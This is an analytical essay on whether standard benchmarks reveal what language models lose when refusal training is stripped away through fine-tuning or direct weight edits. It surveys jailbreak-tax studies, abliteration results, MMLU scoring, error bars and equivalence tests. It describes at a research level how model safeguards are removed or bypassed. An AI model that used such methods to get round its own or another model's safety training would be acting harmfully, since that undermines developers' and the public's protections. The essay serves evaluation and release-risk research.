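# Whether standard benchmarks show what language models lose when their safety training is removed

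## What is removed, what is claimed and why the claim matters

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then trains it again to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse requests the developer regards as harmful, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name the two most common techniques: instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's judgements of its answers. When the model refuses, it withholds what the user asked for, often with a stock apology.

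Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has the weights can change them, and there are two broad ways to remove refusal. One is to train the model further on new examples until it stops refusing. The other is to calculate a direct edit to the weights that suppresses the internal signal refusal depends on. Both produce a stripped model, which is a model whose weights someone has changed so that it no longer refuses what it was trained to refuse. The original model is the released model it was made from. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts many stripped models made by direct editing.

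Papers and release notes often add that the stripped model is otherwise as capable as before. This retention claim usually rests on a few standard tests. A low refusal rate does not show whether those tests would detect a loss, and as Young notes, a model that complies is not necessarily competent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a stripped version of Gemma 7B, a small Google model. Asked how to make a bomb, the model complied but gave what amounts to a recipe for bath salts. A count of refusals would count that answer as a success for the edit.

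### Stripped models and jailbroken models

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. It doesn't change the weights. If the answers get worse, the cause is the prompt, which makes the model work through a disguise, a role or a lot of extra text before it reaches the question. The loss disappears when the user goes back to asking plainly. A model whose safety training has been removed receives the plain question, and any loss is in its weights, so it affects harmless tasks too. The loss measured in one case is therefore a poor guide to the loss in the other.

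The best-known figure concerns mostly prompts. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to know whether answers obtained by getting round a refusal are any good, which is hard to judge when the subject is harmful. They took mathematics and biology questions with known answers, made models refuse them, and then applied eight ways round the refusal. Their measure was

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / baseline accuracy

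where the baseline is the same model before it had any reason to refuse, and the second accuracy counts only the questions on which the bypass worked. The tax reached 92% in mathematics, for methods in which a second model rewrites the prompt, while other methods cost almost nothing. Seven of the eight methods work through the prompt and the eighth is further training, so even this one study holds both kinds of evidence. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, whose main experiments put jailbreak prompts to original models, found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

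These numbers easily end up in discussions of stripped models. Young's review of the literature cites the 92% in the same sentence as two results on models with altered weights. The figure supports Young's point that a model can comply and still answer badly, but it doesn't measure how much performance a model loses when its weights are changed. Arditi and colleagues write that jailbreak prompts may have a significant effect on performance, whereas their edit does not.

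### The form of a retention claim

The claim that a model stripped of its safety training is "as capable as before" is too vague to check unless it specifies the ability, baseline, test and margin. If the original model scores *o* on the test and the stripped model scores *s*, the claim is that *o* − *s* is no larger than the margin *m*.

A test may not measure the ability that a claim is about. MMLU, the test most readily cited for such claims, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so a good score is evidence of knowledge rather than of the ability to write a working program. The natural baseline is the original model, tested with the same prompts, output limits and scoring. Comparing the stripped model with some other model instead shows whether it is still good enough for a purpose.

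The margin, or how far a score can fall and still count as unchanged, is confusing partly because writers express it in two ways. A fall from 80% to 76% is 4 percentage points, or 5% of the original score. An author can set the margin in advance, as the largest loss that would not matter in use, or can check only whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The second approach is more common, but it makes a model more likely to pass as unchanged on a short test than on a long one, because scores on short tests vary more by chance.

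### The claims of 2023 and 2024

The early papers studied how fragile safety training is and measured capability as a supporting check. Qi and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Its weights were not public, but customers could train it further through OpenAI's own service. They tested three retrained versions on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn chat questions whose answers another model grades from 1 to 10. The original model scored 8.00, compared with 7.46 for a version trained on openly harmful examples, 6.62 for one trained to put obedience first, and 6.68 for one trained on Alpaca, an ordinary public collection of instructions.

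They concluded from this that the models "still retain sound general capabilities", with the two lower scores at about the level of Llama-2-13b-chat, a Meta model that scored 6.65. That compares them with a different model. The second version scored 1.38 points lower than its own original on the ten-point scale, a loss of 17%. The Alpaca version was trained on harmless data and remained much more likely to refuse harmful requests. A GPT-4 judge gave the worst harmfulness rating to 31.8% of its answers to such requests, against 91.8% and 87.3% for the other two. Yet its MT-Bench score was almost the lowest. Some of the loss may therefore come from retraining a carefully tuned model on cruder data, whether or not the model stops refusing. Qi and colleagues offer much the same explanation for the Alpaca result.

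They also ran the version whose MT-Bench score fell least, to 7.46, on seven tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. It did worse than the original on all four tasks that ask for a yes or no or a choice among options, and on one of them accuracy fell from 70.9% to 59.8%. It did better on all three that ask for free text, with one score rising from 12.5% to 21.4%. When asked for ten court cases relevant to fair use, it cited real ones, whereas the original had invented hypothetical ones. They reported no intervals for these figures, and the smallest changes could well be noise. Still, a drop of about half a point on MT-Bench accompanied an eleven-point loss on one task and a nine-point gain on another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model keeps or loses a single quantity.

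In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported that further training had cut a much larger open-weight model's refusal rate to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. The abstract also claims that the method "retains capabilities across two general performance benchmarks", but this phrase does not name the benchmarks or give the size of any change in scores.

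Arditi and colleagues went considerably further. Theirs was a direct edit, which they described as disabling refusal "with minimal effect on other capabilities", and they checked it on 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Besides MMLU they used:

- ARC, which consists of school science questions;
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words;
- WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to;
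- TinyHellaSwag, a 400-question sample from a test of plausible continuations;
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

Arditi and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted three kinds of text, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated. They ran the original and stripped models on the six benchmarks under the same settings, without the markers that normally surround a user's message to a chat model. They accepted this departure from ordinary use because a public leaderboard also omitted the markers and because they were interested in relative changes.

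The table gives five of the 13 models, with the original's score first and the stripped model's second, in per cent.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |

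Outside TruthfulQA, most of the differences are small, and some scores rose while others fell. A stripped model passed a test if its score lay within the 99% confidence interval of the original's. Only two models failed any of these tests. Yi 34B fell on MMLU and WinoGrande, and Qwen 7B fell by 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. The GSM8K loss is 13% of Qwen 7B's original score, on the test that demands the most step-by-step working. The mean fall on GSM8K over all 13 models is only about 0.8 points, so the paper's summary, a drop of less than 1% on average, is fair as an average but would be a poor guide for anyone using Qwen 7B. The number of questions in a test also affects which losses count as significant. Llama-3 8B lost 2.5 points on TinyHellaSwag and passed, while Qwen 7B's smaller loss on MMLU, which has many thousands of questions, was significant.

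Arditi and colleagues single out TruthfulQA as the exception. Scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points on all 13 models, and they note that other researchers had seen the same after further training. They attribute the drop to the test's coverage of misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the stripped version accepted it and suggested motives for secrecy. That is worse for a user who wants a true answer, but it may not show a lost ability. The stripped model may be as able as before to recognise that the premise is unfounded and just be less likely to dispute it, in which case the lower score reflects the intended change in behaviour.

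The authors considered each metric "flawed in various ways", so they used several. They had fairly strong evidence about knowledge and short reasoning, but none of the six tests requires a program, a long document or a second turn of conversation.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal correspond to distinct internal directions, so edits may not all remove the same thing. Young edited newer models by several methods, tested their capabilities separately, and found that a small KL divergence at the first token of the answer "did not bound capability loss". KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities lie from another's, and people who make stripped models commonly rely on a small value as a sign that they have done little damage.

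### Two errors and who relies on the answer

Capability loss, in the strict sense, is a fall in what a model can do that remains when prompts, output limits and scoring all suit the model. If a test misses a real loss, the stripped model looks more useful or more dangerous than it is. A test can also make the model look safer than it is by registering a loss that did not occur, for example when a marking program fails to find a correct answer in an unfamiliar layout.

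For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, the false loss is the worse mistake, because nobody can recall weights once they are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that developers must consider the whole range of modified versions that others may make, and treats worst-case capability tests on adversarially retrained models as a necessary step before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test that OpenAI ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model fell short of OpenAI's o3 and added little to what existing open-weight models could do. They write that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

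Their procedure removes refusal and also tries to build up the dangerous skill. This is a sensible precaution, because a loss in one stripped model results from one particular change of weights, and a different method or further training may avoid or repair it. A developer who relied on such damage as a safeguard would be assuming that other people will remove the safety training badly.

Governments face a related problem when they assess misuse. A model's ability limits how much it could help a malicious user, and refusal determines how much of that help the user gets. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before its weights became public. They tested the version that Moonshot was serving, with its safety training in place. Using such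 a result to predict what copies without that training could do assumes that the model keeps its cyber skills when the training is removed, and a stable MMLU score would be weak evidence for that.

People who deploy modified models, for security testing or for fiction that the original model refuses to write, are at risk mainly from losses that benchmarks miss. They chose the model because it complies with such requests, and they may assume that its other abilities are intact. Young cites a case in which a direct edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

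## Multiple-choice tests and the reasoning they do not require

The value of many claims that a model has kept its abilities depends on which losses would lower its MMLU score. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) compiled the test from practice exams and other questions that students had found online. It has about 14,000 test questions, each with four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

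### One question, marked in two ways

A sample question in the paper uses invented units. Four daps are worth seven yaps, five yaps are worth three baps, and the model must find how many daps are worth 42 baps. The prompt starts with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the question, its options, A (28), B (21), C (40) and D (30), and the word "Answer:". A person would convert 42 baps into 70 yaps, then 70 yaps into 40 daps, and choose C.

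Under the original marking scheme, the model writes none of this down. At the end of the prompt it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the tester compares four of them:

choice = whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability after "Answer:"

Suppose the correct answer is C, and the original model gives C a probability of 0.50 and B 0.20. If the version without safety training gives C 0.28 and B 0.27, it is much closer to choosing wrongly but gets the same score. This would be true even if its most likely next token were the first word of a rambling sentence, because the tester compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters and never has the model write a response.

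The other way is to have the model generate text and read its choice from that. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) does this, and counts an answer as right if the option the model outputs exactly matches the correct one. This is closer to ordinary use, but it doesn't necessarily give the model more room to write out its reasoning. The prompt in *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a version of the test in Latvian and Giriama, requires the entire response to be a single letter. Capping the output at a few tokens also prevents written reasoning, since a model that starts by converting baps into yaps runs out of tokens before it reaches C. Even when both the prompt and the cap allow written reasoning, a program has to find the letter in a longer answer, which introduces other errors.

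*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) points out that MMLU sets few rules for prompting, and that testers may or may not ask for written reasoning. Two claims that a model kept its abilities may therefore rest on tests of rather different things, even if both cite MMLU.

### What a letter score establishes

A model can answer many MMLU questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. One asks which statement is true of bromine at standard temperature and pressure, and the answer is that it is a red-brown volatile liquid. A model that has stored this fact can answer immediately, and written reasoning would be little help without it.

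Comparing letter probabilities is a good way to test for such knowledge. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) uses this method because it measures a model's knowledge rather than how well the model follows a required format. A stripped model loses no marks for becoming wordier or for no longer ending its answers in the expected way. If its score matches the original's across thousands of questions, that is good evidence that changing the weights left most of the stored knowledge in place and that the model can still select it.

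A lower score is harder to interpret, because the model must also match the right answer to its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla models, treats this matching as a separate skill. It scored the models on both the letter and the text of the correct option, and gave them artificial questions that required no facts, only the letter of the option that matched a given token. Models may also favour particular letters. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) measured this preference by leaving out the question, making the options equivalent and averaging over all 24 orders of the labels. An edit that disrupted the matching skill or shifted the letter preference could change an MMLU score without removing any knowledge.

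*SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for studying how further training affects safety, describes MMLU as "a strong indicator" of general knowledge and reasoning. This claim is weaker for reasoning than for knowledge. The test doesn't exclude reasoning altogether, because a model can do some calculation internally before it produces a letter. But written working lets a model break a problem into steps and use the result of one step in the next. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that the college mathematics questions often require chains of reasoning, yet under their marking scheme the model can't write out the steps.

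Models tend to score badly on these questions. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to MMLU questions with five solved examples in the prompt. In subjects such as high school mathematics and abstract algebra, mean accuracy was below 50% on most questions. This may be because the models had no room for working, or the subjects may just be hard. Either way, low scores have little room to fall, since a model that scores 35% in abstract algebra is only ten points above guessing. The overall average also hides losses in the smallest subjects, which have only about 100 questions each. If accuracy in one of them fell from 60% to 25%, the MMLU score would fall by about a quarter of a point.

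In a part of their study that involved no jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues measured how much written reasoning helps Claude models on five multiple-choice biology and science tests. For each test, they compared a model's accuracy when it had to answer immediately with its best accuracy across ten prompts, nine of which left room for reasoning. On WMDP Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 86.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, it rose from 53.7% to 78.5%. Choosing the best of ten results slightly inflates the second figure in each case, which might explain the whole gain on WMDP Bio but could not plausibly explain the 25-point gain on GPQA Diamond.

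Both tests are multiple-choice, so a test in that format can measure reasoning, but the model must be allowed to reason before it chooses. If an edit left a model's knowledge intact but made its written reasoning useless, its score on GPQA Diamond would not change when it could answer only with a letter, but could fall by about 25 points when it was allowed to write out its reasoning first.

### Reasoning models before and after an edit

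The most direct evidence on this kind of loss comes from reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they give a final answer. In 2025, researchers studying where in that working a refusal takes shape made stripped versions of four such models by direct editing. The four were Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. The researchers compared each stripped model with its original on three harmless tests: GPQA Diamond; AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers; and BBEH Mini, a short version of a collection of especially difficult reasoning tasks.

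The stripped model did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The losses were typically between 5% and 30% of the original score, so a model that began at 60% would drop to between 57% and 42%. These losses are considerably larger than most of the changes Nikolić and colleagues saw when they altered weights, and larger than the drops of a point or less that Arditi and colleagues usually found on MMLU.

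The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any individual comparison. The error bars show one standard error around each score, a range that would miss the true value about a third of the time. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so if a model attempts each once and solves half, the standard error is about nine points. A fall from 50% to 40%, a relative drop of 20%, would be hard to distinguish from chance. But if the edits made no difference, the chance of a lower score in at least 10 of 12 comparisons would be only about 2%. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because each model contributes three.

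Some of the loss may come from reasoning that the model never finished. The researchers capped output length and counted how often the models were still reasoning when they reached the cap, using a set of harmful requests that the original models refused. With the version of the edit used in the benchmark tests, the proportion rose in all four models, though only to between 2.4% and 4.1%. A second version raised it from 2.4% to 39.9% in GPT-OSS-20B, which sometimes repeated itself endlessly or produced gibberish. The rates on the benchmark questions may have been different. The lower score was a capability loss in the strict sense if the model would have kept repeating itself, but not if a higher cap would have let it finish correctly. A comparison of letter probabilities could not detect the repetition, because it does not require the model to write anything.

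The researchers suggest that refusal and general ability partly share the same internal signals, so removing refusal also damages ability. Another possible explanation, compatible with theirs, is that a small amount of damage builds up over a long answer, because the altered weights affect every token the model writes. Suppose that each step in a solution is right 99% of the time in the original model and 98% in the stripped model, and that one wrong step spoils the answer. On a one-step question, the difference is one percentage point. Over 50 steps, the original would succeed about 61% of the time and the stripped model about 36%. This exaggerates the effect, since real models sometimes correct their mistakes, but it shows how a loss too small to see on a multiple-choice test could become serious in a long solution.

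The experiment doesn't show that MMLU would have missed these losses, because the researchers did not report MMLU scores for the same models. Arditi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on ordinary chat models, with mixed results. Qwen 7B lost a larger share of its score on GSM8K than on MMLU, as one would expect if reasoning suffers more than recall, but Yi 34B's score fell on MMLU and not on GSM8K. The losses in the reasoning models were larger, which could be because GSM8K problems need only a few lines of working, because the two groups used different models, or because their edits differed somewhat.

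### Indirect evidence from jailbreak prompts

The studies of jailbreaks contain more data on recall and reasoning, though mostly from models with unchanged weights.

Nikolić and colleagues examined whether jailbreaks reduce accuracy more on harder problems. They instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics and tested it on four sets of problems: GSM8K and levels 1, 3 and 5 of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Without the instruction or a jailbreak, the model solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems but only 44.5% of those at level 5. At level 5, it lost more than 80% of its original accuracy under one jailbreak and more than 40% under two others. But two of these three jailbreaks caused their largest losses on GSM8K, the easiest set, and the researchers found no apparent rise in loss with difficulty.

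This is weaker evidence against a special effect on reasoning than it may seem. Even the easiest of the four sets requires written working, so the experiment compares easy reasoning with hard reasoning and does not test recall separately. Nikolić and colleagues also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, but relative losses on the two kinds of test are hard to compare. The model scored 79.2% on the biosecurity questions, and a model reduced to guessing would still score about 25%, a relative loss of 68%. In mathematics, where guesses are almost never right, the relative loss can approach 100%.

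Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem because all five of their tests are multiple-choice. For each of 28 jailbreaks, they kept the best score from the ten prompts, then averaged the results. Keeping the best score makes it less likely that an unsuitable prompt would be mistaken for lost ability. The mean relative loss across their models was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without a jailbreak and then averaged across the jailbreaks.

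| Model | WMDP Bio | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 64.6 → 39.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 74.2 → 56.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 83.3 → 68.5 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9 → 87.8 | 92.4 → 87.3 |

The stronger models lost more on GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning, than on WMDP Bio, both in points and as a share of their original scores. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost more points on WMDP Bio (27.1) than on GPQA Diamond (25.5), but it lost a larger share of its original score on GPQA Diamond, where it started lower.

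Averages over the five tests also hide differences between them. Opus 4.6, the strongest model, had a mean loss of only 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort, and most of that came from CloningScenarios, a set of multi-step laboratory problems on which its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory procedures, the average did not change. The fall of 2.1 points on WMDP Bio gave no reason to expect a fall of nearly 24 points on another test.

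To check whether reasoning accounted for such differences, Zhu and colleagues ranked the five tests by how much models gained from written reasoning without a jailbreak. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, this ranking closely matched the ranking by loss, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Haiku 4.5, the correlation was only 0.30. They call the pattern "suggestive rather than conclusive", because there were only five tests, and they differ in subject, length and answer format as well as in the reasoning they require.

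### Whether the pattern carries over to changed weights

The sizes of these losses probably do not carry over to models whose safety training has been removed. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more when they added more text to the question, and that weaker models often failed to recover the disguised question. Neither problem arises when safety training has been removed, because the model can be asked the question directly.

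A preliminary experiment in the same study gives clearer evidence. It tested a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, using 30 open-ended biology tasks that required many steps and tool use. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. This model had little or no refusal to overcome, so the loss must have come mainly from the jailbreaks themselves. Without a jailbreak, the model scored 58.6%, but the study does not compare that with an ordinary Opus 4.6's score, which would be needed to claim that the model retained the ordinary version's abilities.

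The trend with model strength is also hard to apply to models whose safety training has been removed. Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses in stronger models, but Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Stronger models may be better at working through a complicated prompt, but that ability would not protect them from damage to their weights.

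In the one method that did change weights, Nikolić and colleagues trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models further to undo a refusal. Accuracy in both biology and mathematics largely survived. This gives some support to retention claims, but the case is unusual because the researchers had just added the refusal themselves, and it covered a single harmless subject. Training the models to refuse had barely affected their other abilities. The smaller model's accuracy on a set of MMLU questions in the humanities and social sciences went from 83.6% to 84.6% after it was trained to refuse mathematics. Removing such a refusal may also do little damage, while a developer's own safety training is broader and may be more closely tied to the rest of the model. The further training also consisted of ordinary questions and answers in the refused subject, so the model practised the kind of task it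 was then tested on.

The more general idea that a model can keep its knowledge but become worse at using it over many steps may carry over. The results from the four edited reasoning models fit that idea, although they come from different models and a different kind of intervention. To check it directly, a tester could apply the reasoning comparison of Zhu and colleagues to an original model and its stripped version. Both would answer the same multiple-choice questions, first with only a letter and then with as much working as they need. If the two scored alike when they answered at once but the stripped model gained less from working, the loss would be in its reasoning, and a letter-only MMLU score could not have revealed it.

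## Sampling error and answers that change behind a stable average

A test that requires the right ability can still miss a loss if it has too few questions. A finding of no significant difference between a stripped model and its original means only that chance could easily have produced the difference. How useful that finding is depends on how much scores can vary by chance.

### How far chance moves a score

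Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that its authors could have used. The standard error measures how far a score on the sample typically lies from the score on the larger set. If each answer is either right or wrong, then for accuracy *p* on *n* questions

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is about 1.45 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 67.2% to 72.8%. A comparison between two models combines the errors in both scores. If the original and stripped models each scored about 70% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.45² + 1.45²), or 2.05 points, and the 95% interval on the difference would be about plus or minus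 4 points.

Suppose removing the safety training lowered a model's true accuracy from 70% to 67%. Testers making a comparison of this kind would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, they could truthfully report no significant difference, and a reader might well take that to mean no loss.

Arditi and colleagues counted a model as passing if its score fell within the 99% interval around the original model's score. This criterion also allows larger drops on shorter tests. If the original scored 70% on 1,000 questions, a model could score 3.7 points lower and still pass. On the full MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, it could drop only about one point.

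These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Giving both models the same questions

In practice, testers nearly always give both models the same questions. The models then tend to fail on the same hard ones, so an unlucky selection of questions lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that the remaining error depends on how many answers change between right and wrong. If *b* answers go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the fall in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. When the two models are equally accurate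 overall,

standard error of the difference = √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

If 10% of the answers to 1,000 questions change, *b* + *c* is 100 and the standard error is 1 point. The 95% interval is then about plus or minus 2 points, half as wide as before, and the test would detect the 3-point loss about 85% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues adapt McNemar's 1947 test, which counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If accuracy has not changed, each of these questions is as likely to be a loss as a gain. Suppose 60 answers went from right to wrong and 40 went from wrong to right, a fall of two points. If losses and gains were equally likely, 60 or more of the 100 changes would be losses only about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing only the two average scores, as if they were independent, would have put the same fall well inside the four-point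 interval.

When a model samples its output instead of always choosing the most likely token, random variation in its answers adds to the error. Miller recommends having the model answer each question several times or, if it answers with a single letter, recording the probability it gives to the correct one. Recording the probability also reveals drops that right-or-wrong scoring misses because they are too small to change the model's choice.

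### A margin fixed beforehand

Better methods make a real loss easier to find, but failing to find one doesn't establish that a model kept its abilities. That requires evidence that rules out any loss large enough to matter. An equivalence test does this by testing whether the results are strong enough to reject the assumption that the two accuracies differ by at least some margin *m*.

The tester first chooses *m*, then runs both models and calculates a 90% interval for the difference. The models count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of *m* or more and one to rule out a gain of *m* or more. A claim that the stripped model has kept its abilities needs only the first test, because an improvement would not contradict it.

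This standard is hard to meet. With 1,000 questions, 100 changed answers and a margin of two points, the 90% interval extends about 1.64 points either side of the observed difference, so the models pass only if their scores differ by three questions or fewer. Two models with the same underlying accuracy would pass only slightly more than a quarter of the time. A half-point fall would therefore be neither statistically significant nor evidence of equivalence.

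On a long test, by contrast, a loss can be statistically significant even when the model has kept its accuracy to within two points. If 10% of answers changed on 14,000 questions and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, the 90% interval on the loss would run from about 0.4 to 1.2 points. That interval excludes zero but lies entirely below two points.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions such a test needs. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights less precisely, and its developers often claim that the result is as good as the original. If *d* is the share of answers that change,

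*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

In the public results that Singh collected, compression typically changed 14% of answers on MMLU. At that rate, a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions, and a one-point margin requires four times as many, 8,656. On GPQA, compression typically changed 4.8% of answers, so 749 questions would be enough for a two-point margin, but the Diamond subset has only 198.

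The formula gives an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss when accuracy has not changed. Singh presents this as the chance of passing the full test, but that test must also rule out a two-point gain, which lowers the chance to about 60%. Raising it back to 80% would take about 3,000 MMLU questions. All these numbers depend on how often compression changes answers, and removing safety training may change them more or less often.

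Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none was based on a numerical margin set in advance. Among 1,398 comparisons from an older public leaderboard, 5% passed an equivalence test with a two-point margin and 27% showed a significant difference. About 69% did neither, and in those cases the benchmarks had too few questions to show whether compression did any harm.

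### A check on six stripped models

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied whether a model can tell that someone else supplied the opening words of its earlier answer. They removed refusal from six models by editing them directly, and used MMLU to check that the edit had not damaged the models more generally. As a control, they made a similar edit to each original model, targeting a random internal signal instead of the one for refusal.

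Each model answered 1,000 questions without seeing any solved examples. The output could be at most four tokens long, and a program took the first A, B, C or D as the answer. The table gives each original model's accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points after each kind of edit.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change after removing refusal | Change after random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
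| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

The largest fall in accuracy was in Qwen3-32B, from 74.7% to 72.6%. This is 2.1 percentage points, or 2.8% of the original score, although Nguyen and colleagues write that accuracy changed by at most 2.1% of the original score. The average change over the six models is only −0.1 points, so the mean alone would not have shown this fall.

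They report neither error bars nor the number of answers that changed. If the two Qwen3-32B scores came from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the change would run from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.8. Pairing the answers by question would narrow the interval by an amount that depends on how many answers changed. A fall of 2.1 points means that 21 more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If 36 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the interval would run from a loss of 3.5 points to a loss of 0.7. If the counts were 86 and 65, it would run from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 0.3, and the fall would not be significant.

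None of the other 11 changes in the table, five from removing refusal and six from random edits, is larger than 0.7 points. If 10% of answers had been changing each time, changes of a point or more would have been common, so probably few answers changed in those models. If Qwen3-32B's answers were about as stable, a fall of 2.1 points would be hard to explain by chance. Qwen3-32B's score also barely moved after the random edit, which suggests that altering the weights in this way doesn't generally do harm. The fall is therefore more likely real than not, though it deserves some suspicion because it is the largest of six differences.

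For the other five models, the table is decent evidence that MMLU scores hardly changed. But the four-token limit prevents the models from writing out their reasoning, and even the drop in Qwen3-32B's score may reflect a change in how it begins its answers.

### Losses that gains cancel out

Individual answers can also change while the average stays the same, and a longer test would not reveal this. Suppose the original model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After the edit, 50 of those answers are wrong and 50 previously wrong answers are right. Accuracy is still 70%, but the stripped model fails on about 7% of the questions that the original answered correctly.

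Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the questions test. If they are interchangeable exercises in one skill, such as adding fractions, the skill is probably as good as before. If each tests a separate fact, a newly correct answer about the boiling point of bromine doesn't help a user who needs the date of a treaty that the model now gets wrong.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models compressed by six different schemes with the original models on seven tests. Accuracy differed by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. These counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the count on MMLU by a further 43%.

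Dutta and colleagues explain why gains can come near losses, even though a wrong answer can change to either of two other wrong options but only one right one. A model's first and second choices are closer in probability when it is wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. For Llama-2 70B on MMLU, the average gap was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One compressed version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

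At those rates, a model with 500 of 1,000 answers right would lose 25 right answers and change 66 wrong ones. If it chose evenly among the three other options, 22 of the 66 would become right, nearly offsetting the 25 lost. A model with 700 right answers would lose 35 and gain only about 13. In practice the correct option is often the model's second choice, which brings gains closer to losses but doesn't guarantee that they cancel.

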